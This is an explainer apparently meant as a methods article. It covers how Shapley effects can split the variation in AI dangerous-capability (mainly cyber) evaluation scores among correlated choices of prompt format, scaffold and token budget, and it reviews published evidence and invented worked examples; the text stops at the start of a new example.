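# Attributing Variance in Dangerous-Capability Scores to Correlated Evaluation Choices with Shapley Effects

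## What does it mean to attribute variation in a dangerous-capability score?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. The result is usually a score, such as the percentage of hacking tasks the model completes. The score depends on both the model and how the evaluator ran the test, including how the prompt described the task, what software surrounded the model, and how long the model could keep working. Running the same test on the same model in several reasonable ways therefore produces different scores. Attributing that variation means dividing it into shares, one for each choice the evaluator made. Shapley effects are one way to do this. They use a rule from economics for splitting a team's output among its members, and they give non-negative shares that add up to the total variation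 even when evaluators tend to make certain choices together.

AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing reliance on outside evaluators. Companies use the results to make deployment decisions and improve their safeguards. Governments use them to spot emerging risks, and also do some of the testing. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart assessed a Chinese model's hacking skills, including how often it could build a working exploit from a given vulnerability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated network with no deliberately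 planted way in. Both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the network in every completed run.

People who rely on dangerous-capability scores mostly want to know about the model, but the evaluator's choices also affect the scores. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at a small budget and 30% at a large one. That difference could move the same model across a risk threshold.

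### The choices an evaluator makes

Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's ability "elicitation". AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: better prompts, access to tools, software that guides the model through a task step by step, and keeping the best of several attempts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government institutes from several countries varied the three choices that matter most here. They ran two unnamed models on capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles that a model solves by recovering a hidden string from a computer system. The score was the proportion of successful attempts.

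Prompt format is the wording and layout of the model's instructions. The exercise compared a baseline prompt with two others. One asked for chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out the reasoning before acting), and the other combined step-by-step reasoning with a single worked example.

The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its tools and instructions and handles its memory and retries. In the exercise, the models acted on the target system mainly through two tools, one for Bash commands and one for Python scripts, and the testers removed one or the other to see how the models performed without it.

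The elicitation budget is the amount of resources allowed for drawing out the model's ability, measured here mainly in tokens per attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Seah and colleagues capped attempts at 2.5 million tokens and also tried 5 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses AISI data with much higher caps of 50 million tokens on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Those caps count all the tokens the model reads, writes and uses for reasoning. Many evaluators instead cap turns, hours or dollars, and a reader has to convert those limits into tokens before comparing them. The number of attempts and the engineering time spent on the setup are also resources, but a careful record lists them separately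 from the token budget.

These choices are hard to vary independently in practice. A prompt normally describes the tools that the scaffold provides, so evaluators who change the scaffold usually rewrite the prompt to match. When Seah and colleagues removed a tool, they deliberately left the prompt unchanged, and the models sometimes kept trying to call the missing tool. Scaffold and budget are also linked. A 50-million-token attempt is far longer than the text a model can process at once, so AISI gave its models a compaction tool, which lets a model keep track of a long history within a fixed window. In the main experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, the tool replaced earlier turns with a summary. Evaluators who plan short attempts have much less reason to build such a tool, so scaffolds with compaction will tend to have larger budgets than simpler ones.

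### Configurations and expected scores

A configuration is one complete combination of evaluation choices. Write it as

$$X = (X_1, X_2, X_3) = (\text{format}, \text{scaffold}, \text{budget}),$$

with a lower-case $x$ for a particular configuration. The expected score $f(x)$ is the average score that the model would get if the evaluator repeated the test under configuration $x$ indefinitely. Any real evaluation stops after a handful of runs, so it yields an estimate of $f(x)$ with some noise in it. The mathematics calls $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ inputs. They need not be numbers: Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, require a numerical output but allow inputs of almost any type, so the name of a scaffold will do.

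The model and the set of tasks stay fixed, so $f$ describes one model on one test. The mathematics would also allow the model to be a fourth input, and evaluators could then compare its share with those of their own choices. They would like to make this comparison. In its work on token budgets, AISI conceded that it "cannot precisely quantify the relative contributions of scaffold design and model capability". But the model's share would describe variation across a population of models, and someone deciding whether to release one particular model is concerned only with that model.

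The last ingredient is the configuration distribution $P$, which gives each configuration a probability. Once $P$ is in place, $f(X)$ is a random quantity and has a variance, the average squared distance from its mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f(X)) = \sum_x P(x)\,\bigl(f(x)-\mu\bigr)^2, \qquad \mu = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x).$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator can use a basic or an advanced scaffold, and a small budget (2 million tokens) or a large one (50 million). Prompt format makes no difference once scaffold and budget are fixed, so four numbers describe $f$ completely. The last three columns show three possible configuration distributions.

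| Scaffold | Budget | Expected score (invented) | Balanced experiment | Common practice | One laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Small | 10% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Basic | Large | 20% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Advanced | Small | 30% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Advanced | Large | 60% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Under the balanced distribution the mean is 30 and the variance is 350, in squared percentage points.

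Now suppose somebody learns which scaffold the evaluator used, and nothing else. Their best guess at the score is the conditional expectation, the average of $f$ over the configurations that are still possible, weighted by how probable each one now is. For any group of inputs $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_u = x_u] = \sum_{x'} f(x')\,P(X = x' \mid X_u = x_u).$$

In the balanced version of the invented example the best guess is 15 for the basic scaffold and 45 for the advanced one. The guess itself varies with the scaffold, and its variance is 225. That is the variance explained by the scaffold. Some uncertainty is left, because the budget is still unknown, and on average it comes to 125. The two parts add up to the total of 350, and they always do, by the law of total variance:

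$$\operatorname{Var}(f(X)) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_u]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid X_u)\bigr].$$

The first term on the right is the variance explained by knowing $X_u$, and the second is the average variance that remains once $X_u$ is known. The law holds whether or not the inputs are independent. Every method for attributing variance, including Shapley effects, starts from quantities of this kind. The methods differ in how they turn the explained variances of different groups of inputs into one share per input.

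### Variance relative to what?

In the invented example, the scaffold explains 225 of the total variance of 350, or 64%. This share depends on the distribution $P$ as well as on the scaffold. Under the common-practice distribution, where advanced scaffolds mostly come with large budgets, the scaffold explains 441 of 521, or 85%. Under the one-laboratory distribution, the variance is 225 and the scaffold explains none of it, because the laboratory never uses the basic scaffold. The four expected scores are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from $P$.

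So a variance share needs a stated $P$. Owen and Prieur say explicitly that the user chooses it, and the mathematics does not determine which one to choose. A similar problem arises in *generalizability theory*, a branch of educational measurement that studies how far a score would carry over to other, equally acceptable testing conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language models that rate learners' responses, calls the definition of an admissible prompt "a substantive decision, not a technical one". Defining admissible scaffolds and budgets is a substantive decision too.

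One option is to let $P$ describe what evaluators actually do. The share for scaffold then measures how much of the disagreement among published scores for the same model and tasks is associated with differences in scaffold. This is probably what most people mean when they ask why two evaluations came out differently. It is also the hardest $P$ to specify, because evaluators often leave out the details. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources and found that 42 did not document a token budget. Those sources covered software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, so the rate for dangerous-capability tests may be higher or lower.

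A single laboratory may care more about its own score. It can let $P$ cover the configurations it might reasonably have used, and ask how much its score would have changed if it had chosen a different one. Which configurations count depends on the laboratory's circumstances, such as the time available. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, one of them AISI, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team on that schedule could realistically use fewer configurations than a developer with months, so its $P$ should be narrower.

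$P$ can also describe a balanced experiment, which gives every combination the same weight whether or not anyone would choose it in practice. This removes the correlation between choices, but the shares then describe only that designed set of runs. The design also determines which choices can receive a share. McFadyen and colleagues crossed six models with five benchmarks and two kinds of feedback but used a single scaffold, so scaffold variance in their experiment is zero by construction. They warn that other scaffolds could shift the results substantially. The levels chosen for each factor also affect its share. Budgets of 2 and 50 million tokens will generally produce more variance than budgets of 40 and 50 million, even though the model responds to tokens in the same way.

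Misuse risk may call for yet another $P$. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. An evaluator worried about one type of attacker could weight configurations by how likely that attacker would be to succeed in setting them up. I expect that distribution to differ considerably from the one for professional evaluators.

### Defined, estimable, causal

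Every variance share raises three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three.

Is the share defined? For Shapley effects this is the easy part. Owen and Prieur show that the definition works for any output with finite variance, which a score between 0 and 100% always has. Correlated inputs do not break it, and neither do missing combinations, meaning configurations that never occur in the record. (If every configuration gave the same score there would be no variance to divide, but then nobody would be asking.)

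A share can be well defined but still hard to estimate from the available data. Owen and Prieur set computation aside, but it is a serious obstacle for evaluators. The invented example supplied the expected scores and the probabilities. A real evaluator has to estimate the scores from expensive, noisy runs, and either choose the probabilities or infer them from incomplete records.

A choice's share of the variance does not, in general, show what would happen if someone changed that choice. In the common-practice distribution, the average score is 54 with the advanced scaffold and 12 with the basic one, a gap of 42 points. But an evaluator who switches from basic to advanced and keeps the same budget gains 20 points at the small budget and 40 at the large one. The gap is bigger than either gain because the advanced scaffold usually comes with a larger budget. The 85% figure includes the same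 budget effect, since it measures how well the scaffold predicts the score when evaluators choose as they usually do. In real records, the scaffold's apparent effect may also include the effect of engineering time, which is not among the three inputs, because the team that built the advanced scaffold may have spent more weeks fixing bugs.

### The state of the literature

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compute Shapley effects for dangerous-capability scores. *Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (2026) addresses a mathematically similar problem on a different subject, using Shapley effects to rank hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses variance components, a more traditional tool, to split the variance in AI agent leaderboards among models, scaffolds, benchmarks and tasks. It finds that lasting differences between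 models account for less of the variance than scaffolds, benchmark-specific performance and task-specific interactions combined.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) is closer to the setup here because it holds the model fixed and divides the variance among test items, prompt variants and repeated runs. Its decomposition assumes that the random effects are mutually independent, so their variances add. That assumption is reasonable for prompt variants a researcher has written for the purpose, but much harder to defend for a record in which the evaluators with 50-million-token budgets are also the ones who built compaction into their scaffolds.

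## How far do prompt format, scaffold and budget move measured scores?

The elicitation budget has the largest well-documented effect on dangerous-capability scores. Evidence about scaffolds comes mostly from general benchmarks, where the best controlled comparison found gaps of up to 28 percentage points for a single model. Rewording the prompt's instructions has moved scores on hacking tasks by about six points at most, but a faulty prompt template can reduce a model's score on a security quiz to nearly zero.

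### Elicitation budget

The broadest data come from McFadyen and colleagues. They had results from ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, and from five models on The Last Ones, with five attempts per model at each task. Models received feedback on whether they had completed the task, but not on partial progress.

Each attempt could run up to the full cap, and the same runs then supplied the scores at every smaller budget. Let $s_i$ be the final score of attempt $i$, and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The credit for the attempt at budget $t$ is

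$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \kappa_i \le t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and averaging over attempts gives a curve of score against budget. This is economical, because one long run does the work of many short ones. It does assume that the model would have worked in the same way under a tighter cap, which may be wrong for a model that knows how many tokens it has left.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten curves were still rising at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as rising if it gains at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar. On The Last Ones, three of the five curves were still rising at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stalled at a low level, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high one.

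In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular published an earlier study of how extra tokens affect results. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The 8% is a share of tasks, so the average success rate did not necessarily rise by eight points. The runs were fairly cheap, at around $10 on average and always under $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several repeats of each.

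AISI also found that the success rate rises by roughly the same amount every time the budget doubles. With $T$ for the budget in tokens,

$$f(T) \approx a + b \log_2 T,$$

so the gap between two budgets depends only on their ratio. Going from 2 to 50 million tokens takes 4.6 doublings, while going from 40 to 50 million takes about a third of one. The wider pair would give a gap about 14 times as large and, if both budgets in each pair are equally likely, about 200 times the variance. (The straight line can't continue forever, of course, because scores stop at 100%.)

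AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect of token budget as a time horizon, the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For current frontier models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthens the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens. In a study of two simulated networks, AISI also found gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens.

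The horizon figures are rough for long tasks. AISI has noted that its longer estimates rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had near-100% success on the longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber suite, even at 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget can barely raise the score on tasks that a model almost always completes with the smaller one.

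Weak models can also fail to benefit, for a different reason. When Seah and colleagues doubled the cap from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, the two models they tested solved almost no additional tasks. One of them, which they call Model E, had used up its whole allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, a set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. That looks like a model short of tokens. But the transcripts showed it restating the same plan over and over, and extra tokens mostly bought more of the same. So a high rate of attempts that hit the cap does not show that the cap is holding the score down. (One doubling is also a small step compared with AISI's range.)

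The crossed experiment by McFadyen and colleagues was more tightly controlled, but its five benchmarks lie outside cybersecurity. It tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Compaction began once the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if three in a row were equivalent. The table compares the top of each benchmark's usual budget range with the experiment's cap.

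| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

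None of these benchmarks tests dangerous capabilities, and the effect sizes may not carry over to tests that do. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The gain on the two software benchmarks depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's later post reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas the table starts from budgets that were already large.

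The gains also depended on feedback. In half the attempts, each submission returned whether the answer was correct, and in the other half it returned only a confirmation that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, so the larger budget helped there partly by allowing more guesses. Extra guesses are less of a concern for capture-the-flag tasks, where an attacker would normally find out whether a flag or an exploit works.

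HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens did little. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the questions may depend on knowledge that further thinking can't supply, that the language model grading the answers may no longer distinguish between good answers, or that the scaffold may not suit the task. Yet when they split the same total budget across ten attempts and counted only the best, the share of answers scoring above a fixed threshold rose from 50% to 78%.

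### Scaffold

There is little direct evidence on hacking tasks. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) ran one model in four scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. The best single scaffold solved 15, and together the four solved 17 different challenges. A system in which scaffolds shared their findings solved 19. That is four more than the best single scaffold, or 12 percentage points, but the set of tasks was small and the team was testing its own system. Some of the gain could also come from a larger budget, if several scaffolds working together spent more tokens than one.

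Seah and colleagues changed the scaffold much less, removing one tool at a time. Success rates fell slightly, and their statistical analysis showed no significant effect. The models mostly worked around the missing tool, for instance by running Bash commands from inside a Python script. Bash and Python were both still installed on the machine, so the experiment measured the effect of a minor inconvenience and provides little evidence about the effect of a different scaffold.

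The most careful comparison of whole scaffolds uses a general benchmark. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. He registered his predictions and methods in advance. The three scaffolds were:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
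- Planner-actor-rater, in which one role breaks the task down, another carries out the pieces with tools, and a third reviews progress.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it in a fresh prompt.

The design used 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts at each. It called for 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

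| Model | Level 1, defect excluded | Level 2, failures counted as wrong | Level 2, defect excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The "defect" was a fault in how Anthropic's software library handled an error from a web tool. It made some requests fail, mostly in the two planning scaffolds, for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Counting those failures as wrong answers penalizes the scaffolds for a software fault, so excluding them is reasonable. But excluding them leaves a selected set of attempts, because runs that triggered a web error may have been unusual in other ways. The headline gap for Opus is 28 points in this selected set, but 14 points when the failures are counted as wrong answers.

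A bigger problem is that the 28-point gap between ReAct (56%) and planner-actor-rater (84%) mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Starace had planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct ran with its standard set, which had a full web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Haiku's Level 1 results are cleaner evidence, since planner-then-executor and planner-actor-rater had the same tools. Planner-then-executor reached only 22.6%, clearly below planner-actor-rater. Scaffold structure alone can evidently matter a good deal, at least for a small model.

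Small gaps deserve little weight, because the difference between the best and worst of three scaffolds can never be negative, so random variation between runs pushes it upwards. GPT-5.5's 4-point gap could easily be noise. Starace also departed from his plan by switching off the models' reasoning modes to save money, and he did not run the held-out test questions that would have helped rule out memorised answers. Dangerous-capability evaluators who want the strongest performance will usually leave reasoning on, which might change the gaps.

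Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold because they would need less help, but the data did not support this. At Level 1, the three Claude models did follow the predicted order, with gaps ranging from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest. At Level 2, the order broke down, and the largest model had the largest gap. Yet GPT-5.5, also a frontier model, hardly responded to the scaffold. General capability seems to be a poor guide to how much a scaffold will matter.

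Coding benchmarks show somewhat smaller scaffold differences for recent models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that scores for the older GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% with one scaffold to 38.8% with another. For recent Claude and Gemini models, the developers' own scaffolds beat the best open-source ones by only 2–4%. These figures come from separate published reports, so other settings may also have differed. The survey counts prompt design and the amount of compute as scaffold decisions, so the scaffold advantage it reports includes some of their effects too.

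### Prompt format

On hacking tasks, more elaborate prompts have tended to lower scores slightly. Seah and colleagues tested their two alternative prompts on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks. On InterCode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% with the baseline prompt to 62.0% with chain-of-thought instructions and 62.8% with step-by-step reasoning and a worked example. Model F's rate fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% with the same two prompts. On Cybench, where both models succeeded about 10% of the time or less, the reported changes were at most 1.5 points. The prompt had no significant effect in their statistical model, but the confidence intervals were wide enough that a real effect of five points could have gone undetected.

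*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for the separate stages of a network break-in, also tested one paraphrase of each prompt, keeping the task, inputs and required output format the same. Some individual measures changed, but the main conclusions did not. One paraphrase covers little of the range of reasonable prompts, but the result suggests that the exact wording isn't critical.

Much larger effects appear in tests of security knowledge. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight such benchmarks with ten models. In one, the template contained a placeholder for the answer. Four models misread it and scored as much as 90.9 points below comparable models. Some of them produced mostly empty output, and one copied the placeholder. Removing the placeholder fixed the problem. In another benchmark, which asks models to identify attack techniques,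 a single model's scores differed by up to 40 points, with a median of 7, depending on whether the prompt gave no examples, gave a few examples or asked for chain-of-thought reasoning.

Most of this variation reflects how well models follow layout instructions. The program that marked the attack-technique answers read only the last line, so a model could identify the right techniques in its reasoning but get no credit because it left them off that line. A competent evaluator who reads a few transcripts will catch an error that lowers a score by 90 points. The median of 7 points is probably a better guide to the effect that remains after such checks, though it comes from written questions and not from tasks that required models to break into systems.

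There appears to be no published measurement of how far format moves a dangerous-capability score in biology or chemistry. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, in its recommended format. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects exactly the right ones, so a version with partial credit could give quite different scores. Changing the format can also change which questions are usable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a language model to sort the questions in WMDP-Bio, a biology benchmark, into those that make sense only with answer options and those that would still work without them. A comparison of the two formats on the full benchmark would therefore include questions that can't be answered properly without the options.

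*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of prompt sensitivity, uses general benchmarks. It altered the prompts in eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding without changing the correct answers. It introduced typos and stray spaces, added personas or emotional phrases, padded the prompts with quotation marks or line breaks, and paraphrased the questions. The study tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open-weight Llama and Qwen models.

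Their variance split applies the law of total variance to individual answers. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\bigr].$$

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easier than others. The second is large when the model gets the same question right under one version of the prompt and wrong under another. Romanou and colleagues attribute the second term to the prompt. It makes up about half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than 25% for the two commercial ones. They ran each version once, so the second term also includes any randomness in the model's answers and is an upper bound on the prompt's contribution.

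This split applies to answers to single questions, so it doesn't show that prompt format explains half the variance in scores. A benchmark score averages over many questions, and changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a rewording turned half the answers from right to wrong and the other half from wrong to right. All of the variance would count as prompt variance, but the score would stay at exactly 50%. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that real models behave a little like this. Across four models on general language tasks, the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example.

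Average scores change much less than "half" suggests. Across the six multiple-choice benchmarks in *Brittlebench*, the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's (with minimal reasoning) by 9.3. The most harmful paraphrase lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. Paraphrases are the better comparison for a dangerous-capability test, because evaluators choose their wording but don't normally add typos on purpose. Older studies found larger effects. For example, Sadrieh cites a 2024 result in which scores on equivalent formats differed by up to 76 points. Those studies tested earlier models, so their results may not hold for current ones.

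### When one choice changes the effect of another

The effect of a choice often depends on the model, most clearly for token budget. In AISI's data, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million, while the models in Seah and colleagues' exercise gained almost nothing from a doubled budget. Among models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A budget that was large enough for last year's models can therefore understate the improvement in this year's.

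The effects of scaffold and format also depend on the model. Starace firmly rejected the hypothesis that the scaffold had an equal effect across his five models ($p < 0.0001$). The planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat ReAct at Level 2 for the Claude models, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was small enough to be chance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It found gaps from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus, although the scoring method changed along with the format. An evaluator therefore can't assume that variance shares measured on one model apply to another.

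$f$ includes interactions among the three choices, and there is some evidence of them. When Seah and colleagues removed the Python tool, the models still solved most of the InterCode tasks they had solved before but used far more tokens, with reported increases of 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The 120-fold figure is hard to believe, because it implies that Model F had used only about 4,000 tokens per attempt with all its tools. Still, if working around a missing tool takes anything like that many extra tokens, removing one would lower scores much more under a tight cap than under the 2.5 million tokens the models had. At Level 2, Starace's ReAct scaffold averaged 22 tool calls per attempt and the planner-then-executor scaffold averaged 6.4, so a low cap on turns would probably lower ReAct's scores first.

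The audit by Berriche and colleagues includes a case in which format, budget and model interacted. One security benchmark cut off the model's output at the first line break because it was designed for short answers. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so its output was cut off before it reached an answer. Letting the model continue past the line break, giving it enough tokens to finish reasoning and removing the reasoning before marking raised its score by 85.9 points. All three changes were necessary, so it makes no sense to ask how many of those points belong to the budget alone. None of the other nine models had this problem.

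We know less about how large such interactions are in a well-run dangerous-capability test. Seah and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so their results can't show whether a prompt's effect depends on the tools or the token cap. McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold in their controlled experiment, and Starace did not vary the budget. In the invented example, the larger budget adds 10 points with the basic scaffold and 30 with the advanced one. Measuring those two effects in a real test would take a crossed design, which runs the same model on the same tasks under every combination of at least two scaffolds and two budgets.

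## Why do ordinary variance breakdowns fail when evaluation choices are correlated?

The usual way to divide variance gives a share to each input and each interaction between inputs, and the shares sum to 100%. This works only if the inputs are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Evaluation choices are rarely independent. When they are correlated, the standard formulas count some of the variance twice or leave some of it out, and the best-known correction can give a choice a negative share.

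### Why the choices go together

Large token budgets tend to come with compaction because long attempts succeed less often without it. *CyberFactory* (2026), a study of training models for cybersecurity work, compared compaction with keeping the full history and with truncating it. Compaction gave the highest success rate under the same scaffold and time limit. On tasks that needed more than 40 tool interactions, it raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points and reduced failures from running out of context by 11.7. McFadyen and colleagues add that poor context management can make a score seem to level off when the model could still have improved. An evaluator who tries a large budget with a simple scaffold may therefore see little benefit and return to a smaller budget, which makes that combination rare.

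Some evaluators never turn compaction off. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests agents on attacking and defending computer systems, applied compaction in every run once the history filled 90% of the model's context window. Its results can show how scores change with the budget only for scaffolds that compact.

Scaffolds also come with their own tools and wording. In Starace's comparison, ReAct kept its default prompt and its own tools, while planner-actor-rater needed separate instructions for each role. Sometimes a prompt and a scaffold can't be combined. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras, considers a scaffold called a Recursive Language Model. When Gringras passed it a benchmark's restrictive instructions, they suppressed the scaffold's own functions in all ten cases he tried with GPT-5.2.

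All three choices depend on money and staff time. Starace notes that METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did lighter elicitation for the rest. Starace worked alone and had to economise. A team that can afford weeks of scaffold engineering can probably also afford long attempts and somebody to improve the prompts. There seems to be no published estimate of the strength of this correlation, and producing one would be hard while so many evaluators don't report their token budgets.

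Researchers sometimes change several settings together on purpose. In another comparison, *CyberFactory* tested a model with and without special instructions for analysing vulnerabilities. The model had a higher success rate with the instructions, but it also got five separate 15-minute attempts per task instead of one 60-minute attempt. This was reasonable for a project trying to produce training data quickly, and the paper acknowledges that the two conditions had unequal computing resources. However, the difference in success rates does not measure the effect of the instructions at a fixed budget.

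### When a scaffold changes the question format

*Safety Under Scaffolding* contains an unusually well-documented case of one evaluation choice changing another. It covers bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, so its numbers may not carry over to dangerous capabilities. Gringras ran six models on four benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. ReAct and a scaffold with a built-in critic each lowered the overall share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin he set in advance for treating scaffolds as equivalent. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points.

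The map-reduce scaffold has the model split a question into parts, answer each part in a separate call, and combine the results. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, which made the questions open-ended. In a sample of 150 runs, 75 of the inputs to the splitting step contained options, but at most five of the prompts for any one of the separate calls did.

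Format makes a difference on its own. On identical items, open-ended versions scored 19.6 points higher than multiple-choice versions for sycophancy and 4.8 points higher for bias, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. (As noted earlier, the marking method changed along with the format.)

Gringras then crossed format with scaffold in a smaller experiment. Five models answered 220 items in each format, both directly and through a scaffold that gave the whole question to three separate calls and merged their answers. Within each format, the scaffold made little difference. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

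In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". Starace also summarises that work as finding small scaffold effects once format is held constant. The paper's October 2026 revision is rightly more cautious. The crossed experiment used a scaffold that showed the full question to every call, not the map-reduce scaffold that had caused the 7.3-point drop.

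A more direct test put the answer options back into the map-reduce prompts for 200 questions. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of Llama 4's 7.5-point loss. Restoring the options also changed the prompts in other ways, so even the recovered part may have more than one cause. Lost answer options probably explain much of the map-reduce effect for most of the models, but they don't explain all of it.

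The scaffold's wording also affects scores. In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. Compared with answering directly, the most forceful request to check for bias lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark by 2.3 to 22.0 points, depending on the model. The mildest version changed it by less than 4 points. Anyone who recorded only the scaffold's name would attribute all of these changes to the scaffold.

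### Functional ANOVA and Sobol' indices

ANOVA is short for analysis of variance. *Functional ANOVA* writes the expected score as an overall average plus separate contributions from each input and each combination of inputs. With two inputs,

$$f(x_1,x_2) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2).$$

Here $f_0$ is the mean score, and $f_1(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_1=x_1] - f_0$ is the change in the expected score from learning the first input. The term $f_2$ is defined the same way for the second input, and the interaction $f_{12}$ is what remains of $f$ after subtracting the other three terms. More inputs add more terms of the same kind.

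The next example uses new invented scores in which budget matters more than scaffold, as the evidence so far suggests it often does. The budgets are again 2 million and 50 million tokens, and prompt format stays fixed.

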